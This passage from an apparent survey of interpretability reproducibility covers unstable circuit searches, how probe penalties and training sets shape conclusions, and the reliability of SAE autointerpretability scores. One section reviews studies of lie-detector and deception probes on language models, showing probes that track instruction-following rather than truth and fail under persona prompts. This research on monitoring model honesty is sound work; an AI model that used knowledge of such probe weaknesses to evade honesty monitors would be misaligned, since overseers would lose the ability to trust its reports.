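Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the settings. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical circuit of the set, which had 28 edges. Another configuration gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only 3 edges with the typical one, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either.

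The two configurations differed in two settings. The 28-edge circuit used the sum of the scores and mean activations as replacement values, while the 10-edge circuit used the median of the scores and values from the corrupted prompt. Changing only the replacement values in the first configuration gave a 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 edges were also in the 28-edge circuit. The major change came only when the sum was also replaced by the median.

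Containment distinguishes a nested circuit from a different one. It divides the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit:

containment(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

All the edges of the 16-edge circuit are also in the 28-edge circuit (a containment of 1), but only 3 of the 10-edge circuit's edges are (0.3). *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Across three seeds, its IOI circuits had a median Jaccard index of 0.53 but a containment of 0.93, so they differed mostly in size. We don't know whether ordinary models would give circuits that are this nested.

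The effect of each setting varied between models and tasks. For IOI in GPT-2 small, replacing the sum with the median left all 20 edges of the circuit unchanged. Switching to a variant of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations instead of inputs gave a 5-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the 20-edge circuit, although both disagreed with the model on about 10% of prompts. In the Llama models, the IOI and agreement circuits from every configuration disagreed with the model on more than half of the prompts, so differences between these circuits are less informative.

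Méloux and colleagues also varied the amplitude of the noise they used to corrupt prompts for GPT-2 small. The overlap between circuits was most variable at an amplitude of about 0.2, so the amplitude affects which edges a search finds.

Even so, the searches selected from a small part of the graph. When the researchers varied several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of 330 circuits. About half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and fewer than ten appeared in more than 80%. The edge from the MLP in layer 10 to the output appeared most often, in 91.5% of the circuits. This suggests that the circuits share a stable core, while other edges depend on the settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses such counts to give each edge a stability score, the share of pruning settings under which the edge survives.

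Méloux and colleagues note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid. Some of it could come from small samples or estimation error, which researchers can reduce. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) addresses the separate question of whether a unique explanation exists even with unlimited data.

### The flip rate of a written claim

Mahale extended the comparison from circuits to the sentences a researcher would write about them. The study, a single-author preprint from August 2026, tested one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, IOI. It was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. Such documentation is useful only if a second analyst with the same model and tools would describe the system in a compatible way.

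The study is a multiverse analysis with a plan that Mahale registered before running it. The grid had seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation:

- seven ways of scoring edges
- seven types of ablation
- four corruptions, which affect only five of the ablation types
- four metrics
- three thresholds for accepting a circuit
- two versions of the prompts
- five seeds, which determine the sample of prompts

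The ablations and corruptions give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. Combining these with 7 scoring methods, 2 prompt versions and 5 seeds gives 1,540 searches, and applying 4 metrics and 3 thresholds to each search gives 18,480 specifications. One scoring method failed with a software error on all 220 of its searches, which left 15,840 specifications.

A fixed program translated each circuit into a claim about where the behaviour is located (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because its own variation would have affected the result. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, give different claims. If n_c of N specifications give claim c, it is:

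F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The modal share is the proportion of specifications that give the most common claim. For example, if five of ten specifications give one claim, three give a second and two give a third, the modal share is 50% and the flip rate is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 69%.

Only 7,561 specifications gave a claim. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and the mean Jaccard index was 0.14. The flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for the nine claims that occurred. The most common claim, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour is distributed and mostly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mostly in the late layers.

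The other 8,279 specifications, or 52%, gave no claim because no circuit met the threshold. The failure rate was only 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit. It was 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, 68% for the logit difference and 63% for KL divergence. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the specifications that gave a claim instead of the planned 25%, and the flip rate might have been higher or lower with a balanced set. Mahale disclosed the uneven failure rates before registering the plan and reports the resulting composition.

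Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on one choice, by comparing only specifications that share it.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt version | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The metric matters most, but no single choice removes the disagreement. The seed had almost no effect, whereas bootstrap resampling considerably changed the circuits found by Méloux and colleagues. These results are compatible because a different sample can change many edges without moving most of them to other layers, and the claims are too coarse to reflect such changes.

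### Circuit size

Circuit size had a larger effect than any of the seven choices. It ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, depending on the threshold and the other settings. When Mahale removed size from the claim and kept only the layers, the flip rate fell to 57.3%. When Mahale also compared only circuits of equal size, it fell to 27.1%, so more than a quarter of these pairs still placed the behaviour in different parts of the model.

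That average hides large differences between circuit sizes. The table compares the circuits from the search with random circuits of the same size, using the claims about layers and spread.

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, search | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
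| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The equal-size average of 27% gives every pair of specifications the same weight, and almost 90% of these pairs come from circuits with 10 or 10,000 edges. It is therefore roughly an average of the rates at those two sizes, which were 45% and 0%. At sizes from 10 to 2,000 edges, the rate was between 34% and 58%.

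The comparison with random circuits also reverses when size is held fixed. Over all sizes together, circuits from the search had a higher flip rate than random ones (73.2% against 67.7%), but at equal sizes their flip rate was lower (27.5% against 42.3%). Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch all 156 heads and MLPs, so they always produce the same claim, and their perfect stability is not evidence about the model. Random circuits were therefore more stable between 500 and 2,000 edges, and only the smaller sizes show that the search finds real structure.

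Mahale argues that the measured flip rate is a lower bound because the grid leaves out defensible options such as optimal ablation, but adding specifications that agreed with the most common claim would lower the rate. The grid also gives every combination equal weight, including some that a careful researcher might reject after looking at the circuit.

Testing a second model would help show how well these numbers generalize. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160M with 924 searches but had not run it when the preprint came out. No results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

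### Many circuits for one mechanism

Two circuits could share few edges and still do the same computation. If a model can pass the same information along several routes, a search that removes unnecessary edges must keep one route and discard the others, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with their sequence-copying task on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They grouped words by how often they occur in the models' training data and built prompts from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, keeping the copying rule the same. They ran ACDC on three new samples of prompts per condition for each model, which produced 75 circuits.

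The circuits looked specialized. Their average Jaccard index ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 depending on the model, and circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable in every model.

If the edges found for only one band were specialized for it, they should mainly improve accuracy on that band's words. Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's specific edges to the edges common to all five conditions, then divided the average gain on the other conditions by the gain on the band itself. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band itself and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 81% to 97%, so the edges helped the other conditions almost as much as the band they were found for.

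In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last token in these models with its value from a prompt in another band. The output changed to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

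Repeating the search on the same band with different samples of prompts also produced different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet a circuit found with one sample was about as accurate on another sample's prompts as on the prompts used to find it.

These tests could have missed real specialization, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case where it existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms from one, at least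 in tiny models where they are cleanly separated.

In the copying task, circuits found on rare words in Pythia-1.4B were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found that circuits transferred broadly, but did not find this asymmetry. Both tasks are simple, and all the natural models belong to one family.

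### Whether the two results conflict

Mahale addresses this objection by measuring whether the IOI circuits give the right answer on the same prompts. The average pair agreed on 60.3% of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

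Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average pair had a kappa of 0.015, which implies chance agreement of about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

The strength of this argument depends on how well the circuits perform. Their accuracy rose with size, from 51% to 95%. A circuit that is right on 51% of prompts does about as well as guessing between two names, so low agreement between such circuits shows that they fail to reproduce the behaviour, not that they use different mechanisms. A third of the specifications had only 10 edges. Many of these may have passed the threshold because comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing a circuit, and a circuit can be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to produce it.

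Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts agree on 90.5% by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) and can disagree on at most 10%. A kappa near zero then means only that their rare errors fall on different prompts, which could also happen with two versions of one mechanism. Kappa is most informative for circuits of middling accuracy. It stayed below 0.05 at every size, so the circuits of middling accuracy do seem to behave differently, though each may contain only part of the mechanism.

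Chance also affects the agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples, but two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% by chance. Their main evidence comes from the transfer and replacement tests, which Mahale did not run.

The two results are largely compatible because the studies compared different kinds of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed, changed only the words in the prompts, and used circuits that reproduced at least 80% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. Mahale varied the settings, used methods that score edges separately, and accepted circuits of very different quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that such methods can do badly when circuits are small. In models above 160 million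 parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79% to 99%. Changing the words can therefore produce different circuits for the same mechanism, and changing the settings can also produce circuits that miss part of it.

Running the transfer and replacement tests on only the accurate circuits from a grid like Mahale's would show whether different settings also lead to the same mechanism. Even if they do, the flip rate would still matter for documentation, because someone reading only one analyst's report could not tell that the stated location depended on the settings.

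## The penalty and training set of a linear probe

Fitting a linear probe involves fewer choices than searching for a circuit, but the probe's choices can still change the conclusion. Researchers usually take a probe's high accuracy on new examples as evidence that the model represents a concept, and its weight vector as the direction that represents it. Changing the penalty often leaves the accuracy nearly the same but turns the weight vector by a large angle. Changing the training examples can change both the accuracy and the weight vector.

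### Two ways to fit a probe

Suppose a researcher has activations xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize:

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

The first term is the penalty and the second is the loss, which is small when the score w·xᵢ + b is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label. C multiplies the loss, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the widely used scikit-learn library follows this convention. Because the loss is a sum, duplicating every training example has the same effect as doubling C. An L1 penalty replaces ‖w‖² with the sum of the absolute values of the weights and tends to set most weights to exactly zero.

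A difference-of-means probe has no penalty to choose. Its weight vector points from the average activation of the negative examples to that of the positive ones, and it classifies x as positive if x lies on the positive side of the midpoint:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

w·(x − (μ₊ + μ₋)/2) > 0

The difference-of-means probe has no penalty, but logistic regression approaches its direction as the L2 penalty grows. As the penalty grows (C goes to zero), the weights shrink and their direction turns towards μ₊ − μ₋. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes the same limit for ridge regression, which also uses an L2 penalty but predicts a number instead of a class.

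### A cue that always agrees with the concept

A constructed example shows how the penalty can determine whether a probe generalizes. Suppose the first number in an activation represents sentiment, with a value of 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The second number represents a stylistic cue, such as exclamation marks. In the training set, it is 2 for every positive review and −2 for every negative one. A probe gives each review a score of exactly 1 or −1 if its weights satisfy:

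w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

The weights (0.2, 0.4) have the smallest L2 penalty of all those that satisfy this equation, and (0, 0.5) have the smallest L1 penalty. Both fit the training data perfectly. Reviews without the cue have 0 as their second number, so the L2 weights give them scores of 0.2 and −0.2, which have the right signs. The L1 weights give every such review a score of 0 and do no better than guessing. A researcher studying the same model would therefore report that sentiment generalizes across styles if they used the L2 penalty, but not if they used the L1 penalty.

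The L2 penalty still leaves weight on the cue. If a positive review has a cue of −2, the L2 weights give 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign. A better training set solves the problem more reliably. Adding one positive review with a cue of −2 adds the equation w₁ − 2w₂ = 1. Only the weights (1, 0) satisfy both this equation and the original one, so the penalty no longer affects which exact fit the probe finds.

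### Control tasks and selectivity

Early work on probes worried more about memorization than about misleading cues. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, which assign each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always have label 7 and "run" label 3. A probe can do well on such a task only by memorizing which label belongs to which word. They then defined:

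selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points. A probe with 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 70% on the control task has a selectivity of 25 points and gives better evidence about the model, despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective, and that some forms of regularization made them more selective.

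In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argued that even linear probes can be too complex for a task and overfit. They treated the L2 penalty as a prior assumption that the weights are small. For each representation, they chose the probe and penalty with the highest Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all weights that the prior allows. A probe that could fit almost any labels spreads its probability over many possible labelings, so it gives the observed labels a low probability. Across 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than trained ones on this measure, although they had outperformed trained ones in some earlier studies.

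Neither check would detect the cue in the constructed example. The cue is a real pattern in the data, so a probe can use it without memorizing anything.

### How much the penalty changes accuracy

Several studies have found that probe results hardly depend on the penalty. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, probed models that predict missing labels in tables. In one of them, TabPFNv2, mean probe accuracy stayed near chance through most layers, then rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. The pattern across layers was the same for every penalty from C = 0.01 to C = 100. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the AUC of a hallucination probe varied by at most 0.8% between C = 0.001 and C = 10. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, found that a probe-based score for evaluating SAEs was stable between C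 = 0.001 and C = 1.

An overly strong penalty can sharply reduce a probe's accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on 64,000 examples with 11 classes, and one layer's accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.418 when C was set to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. This makes C about 0.000016, though it may look like a harmless rescaling because it turns the summed loss into an average. The best value of C also varies between studies. *Refit the Probe* found lower accuracy at C = 0.1 and settled on 1.0, while *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) got its best results with C = 0.001 on all three of its datasets.

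Stable accuracy supports a claim that some information is readable at a given layer, but it doesn't show that the probe's weight vector is stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* finds that concept directions from logistic regression vary less under a stronger penalty.

### Probes that predict well but don't affect the output

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the penalty also affects a probe's causal role. They compared ridge regression with ordinary least squares (OLS), the same method without a penalty. Their analysis uses the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The probe's weight on each component is:

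w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Setting λ = 0 gives OLS.

Suppose a probe is trained on 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σ/√n, where σ is the component's standard deviation and n is the number of examples. This gives an OLS weight of about 0.0011 for a component with σ = 10 and about 1.1 for one with σ = 0.01. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces the second weight to about 0.00009 and hardly changes the first.

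This problem barely shows in the predictions. A weight of 1.1 on a component that varies by 0.01 contributes as much to the score as a weight of 0.0011 on one that varies by 10. But the probe's direction now lies almost entirely along the low-variance component, where activations differ so little that swapping their values changes almost nothing.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They trained probes to predict the birth year from the activation at the end of the name. They then patched the value along the probe's direction from one person's prompt into another's and measured how close the model's predicted decade came to the first person's. For example, after patching from someone born in the 1980s to someone born in the 1920s, they measured how close the prediction came to the 1980s. They also trained a direction with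 DAS, which searches for directions by their effect on the output. The table shows mean squared errors (lower is better).

| Direction | Error in predicting the year | Error after the intervention | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

The OLS probe predicts the year best on these examples, but intervening along its direction gives the same error as not intervening. The DAS direction steers the output best, although it predicts the year least accurately. A DAS search restricted to the 100 components with the largest OLS weights found no direction that changed the output.

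Testing on new examples reveals the problem in Llama, where the OLS error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out people while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. It doesn't reveal the problem in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process. There, the OLS probe had a lower error than the ridge probe even on held-out sequences (0.0004 versus 0.0049), but intervening along the OLS probe's directions had virtually no effect. Choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy would therefore have selected the wrong probe.

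Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions instead, but their evidence comes from one language model. They selected λ from about a dozen values using the same intervention error that they report, which slightly favours ridge. Even the best ridge probe only halved the error in Llama. They also didn't test whether the result carries over to logistic regression, which most probes in interpretability research use.

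### Difference of means on clinical notes

The fitting method can matter more when the test text is unlike the training text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. The study trained logistic probes with C = 1.0 on 400 of the textbook-style questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

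On the other 100 questions, the average AUROC was 0.775 for the textbook style and 0.631 for clinical notes, the hardest register for every model. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.488, so the signal wasn't an artifact of the fitting. A difference-of-means probe scored 0.070 higher on clinical notes on average.

Mishra and colleagues take this gain as evidence that the L2 penalty ties the logistic probe too closely to textbook language. However, logistic regression approaches the difference of means as the penalty gets stronger, so the penalty at C = 1.0 may instead have been too weak. The best setting in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, C = 0.001, fits this explanation. Repeating the clinical-note test at several values of C could distinguish the two explanations.

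### The layer and the token

Mishra and colleagues also found that the rule for choosing a layer changes the average drop in AUROC from the textbook register to the other three. The drop was 0.095 when they picked the best layer for each model and register on the test questions, 0.080 when they picked one layer per model for its average over all four registers, and 0.160 when they picked the layer from textbook questions alone. Someone who deploys a probe without examples of the new register can only use the last rule, so the smaller figures are optimistic for that purpose.

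Researchers also have to choose which tokens a probe reads. Smith and colleagues compared two options when they probed for harmful requests in layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the highest value over all tokens was generally best, but reading only the token that ends the user's turn did about as well. They suspect that the model gathers information about the request at that token, in which case the choice could matter more for other tasks.

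### What plain word statistics can decode

A probe with a well-chosen penalty and layer may still decode information that was already present in the words. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained ridge probes on Llama-2 that predicted where places are and when historical figures died, and took this as evidence of "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings instead of Llama's activations. Each word has one fixed vector that summarizes which other words it appears with. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name in context.

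Probes on static vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.50 to 0.59, and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Texts about nearby places share vocabulary about language, food and climate, and texts about people from the same era also share vocabulary, so a probe can use these associations to roughly estimate location and year of death.

Barenholtz found similar results for claims about inner states. Static vectors separated sentences about pain from matched control sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. They also predicted which of 12 emotions a story described, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, although the stories never named the emotion. Leaving out the emotion word therefore does not rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. The stories were new but followed the original prompt, because the original stories were not public.

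Llama-2 did considerably better on places and people, with a reported R² of up to 0.91. Barenholtz found that most of this difference, which could be taken as evidence of a richer representation, came from placing people in the right century and places in the right country. Within a country or century, both kinds of representation ordered items poorly. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people or places that share a name, matched Llama-2-7B on years of death and Pythia-2.8B on coordinates.

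Barenholtz's result shows that a probe on activations needs to beat a probe on static vectors, not just chance, before its accuracy counts as evidence of anything beyond word associations. It doesn't show that language models lack a world model, because static vectors also contain real information about geography, and Barenholtz didn't repeat the experiments in which researchers changed a representation and observed the model's behaviour.

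### SAE latents against dense probes

Claims that SAE-based probes work better also depend on the baseline. A dense probe uses all the numbers in an activation, while a sparse one uses only a few SAE latents. Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to generalize better because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less able to rely on misleading cues. With enough latents, sparse probes separated harmful from harmless requests nearly perfectly on prompts like those in training, but both they and the best single latent did worse than dense probes on new jailbreaks.

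An earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE latents were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, because the researchers could take each latent's highest value over a whole prompt before training the classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that pooling latents this way sometimes beat dense probes that read a single token, but didn't systematically beat probes with a small attention head, which can also combine information from several tokens. According to Smith and colleagues, sparse SAE probes rarely won in Kantamneni's comparison over many datasets. They had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, and possibly when there was little training data.

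SAEs helped Smith and colleagues clean their training set. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless requests included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed formatting differences like this one before training the final probes. This also helped the dense probes, which could otherwise have used the punctuation and generalized worse. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar errors without an SAE by reading the texts that most activated a linear probe.

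### The training set of truth and deception probes

Researchers can easily remove misleading question marks from a probe's training set once they notice them. In training sets for truth and deception probes, the misleading cue is often harder to remove because it is part of how researchers create the two classes.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined a common way to train a probe. The model receives the same true statement after a system prompt that tells it to be honest and after one that tells it to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. Across 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

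These shares depend on which options the researchers included. They compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma, and adding very early layers would probably have raised the layer's share. The dominance of the prompts is harder to attribute to the choice of options. The default prompts gave an average AUC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and picking the best prompts for each dataset gave 0.797, which is an upper bound because the prompts were chosen using the test results. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information and the training prompts had led the probe to a different direction.

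*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found the same gap on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on a particular type of lying scored about 0.28 on other types of truth, far below chance. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one. A poor transfer result therefore doesn't prove that the model has no general truth direction, because the training set may have been too narrow for the probe to find it.

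Perfect transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUC of 1.000. The paper warns that all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template instead of deception.

Medical text shows a similar dependence. The textbook probes of Mishra and colleagues lost 0.21 in AUROC on questions from a different medical exam. Rewriting 100 of those questions, but not their answers, in the training style made almost no difference (0.559 compared with 0.561). When Claude rewrote both the questions and the answers, as it had for the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.727. The probes may therefore depend partly on how Claude phrases right and wrong answers.

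von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly which cues probes had learned. They compared eight probes from earlier work that differed mainly in their training data. The test questions had clear answers, such as whether the Earth is round, and the models answered them either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A good probe should flag the persona's answer as false.

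In the first test, the two answers had different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second, both answers came after the same persona prompt. In the third, the correct answer disobeyed the prompt and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

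| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions where the instructions demand a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

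In the first test, the four earlier probes in the table look about equally good. With the same persona prompt, two of them fall below chance. In the third test, all four usually rank the false answer above the true one, which suggests that they track whether an answer follows instructions. Models usually tell the truth when they follow instructions, so the two coincide in most training sets, as sentiment and exclamation marks do in the constructed example.

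The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues built. Its training set includes questions where following the instructions means giving a wrong answer, so obedience no longer predicts truth. Its perfect score in the third test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate obedience from truth. The persona tests are stronger evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

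Another approach restricts the directions a probe can use. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) trained deception and sycophancy probes only on the main directions along which personas differ. These probes transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the full activations. Excluding the other directions before training works somewhat like a penalty, but it helps only if the concept lies within the chosen directions.

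Removing the known cues may not be enough. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes for misleading cues from obedience, the likelihood of an answer and the persona's beliefs. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect in all three tests. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so it probably relies on a cue that none of the tests covers.

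## The scores used to rank features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can score a probe against known labels, but SAE latents come without labels, so researchers rank latents and whole SAEs by proxy scores for quality. These scores depend on the prompts, samples and random seeds used to compute them, and different choices can change the ranking even if the SAE stays the same.

### How automatic interpretability scoring works

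An SAE can have millions of latents, far too many for people to label by hand. In automatic interpretability, one language model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description, such as "names of diseases". Another model, the scorer, sees only the description and predicts where the latent activates. The better its predictions, the higher the score. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four versions:

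- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection:** the scorer decides which passages activate the latent, and the score is an AUROC.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether these are the tokens that activate the latent. This score is also an AUROC.
- **Purity:** the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the score measures whether the clear cases activate the latent most strongly.

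They applied these scores to SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with at most 267 latents per experiment. They used Gemini Flash for all the scoring and then changed one part of the procedure at a time. The text came from the Pile, other web pages, Wikipedia or computer code. They drew five random samples of ten passages from the 100 that activated each latent most strongly. They used either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, and reworded each description three times.

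### How far a latent keeps its score

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in a score comes from real differences between latents:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between latents, and σ²_within is the variance of one latent's score when the procedure changes. If these variances are 0.04 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.8, so a latent that scores well once will probably score well again. If they are 0.04 and 0.36, the ICC is 0.1, and we can learn little about the latent from a single score. Estimates of the ICC can fall slightly below zero when the latents differ no more than repeated scores of the same latent. Researchers usually call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.75 good.

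| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Sample of passages | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Sample of passages | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
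| Wording | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affected any score except fuzzing. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could make the scores look more stable than they are. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the descriptions for Pythia, the intraclass correlation (ICC) stayed high for detection (0.87) but fell to 0.46 for purity. Detection was also the most stable score when the explainer or the corpus changed, though its ICC was still poor when the corpus changed. The ICC for fuzzing may be low partly because nearly all latents scored close to chance, so their scores differed little.

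A low ICC across corpora may reflect specialization rather than a fault in the score, since a domain-specific latent should score differently on Wikipedia and on code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and the other collection of web pages, which are so similar that specialization is an unlikely explanation. Scores changed most when a different random sample of passages was drawn from the same corpus, which should have left them unchanged.

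One Pythia latent responds to algebra. In all five samples, the explainer described it in nearly the same words, as algebraic or mathematical equations and variables. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the descriptions therefore wouldn't reveal how much the simulation score varies.

### Steady averages and unsteady rankings

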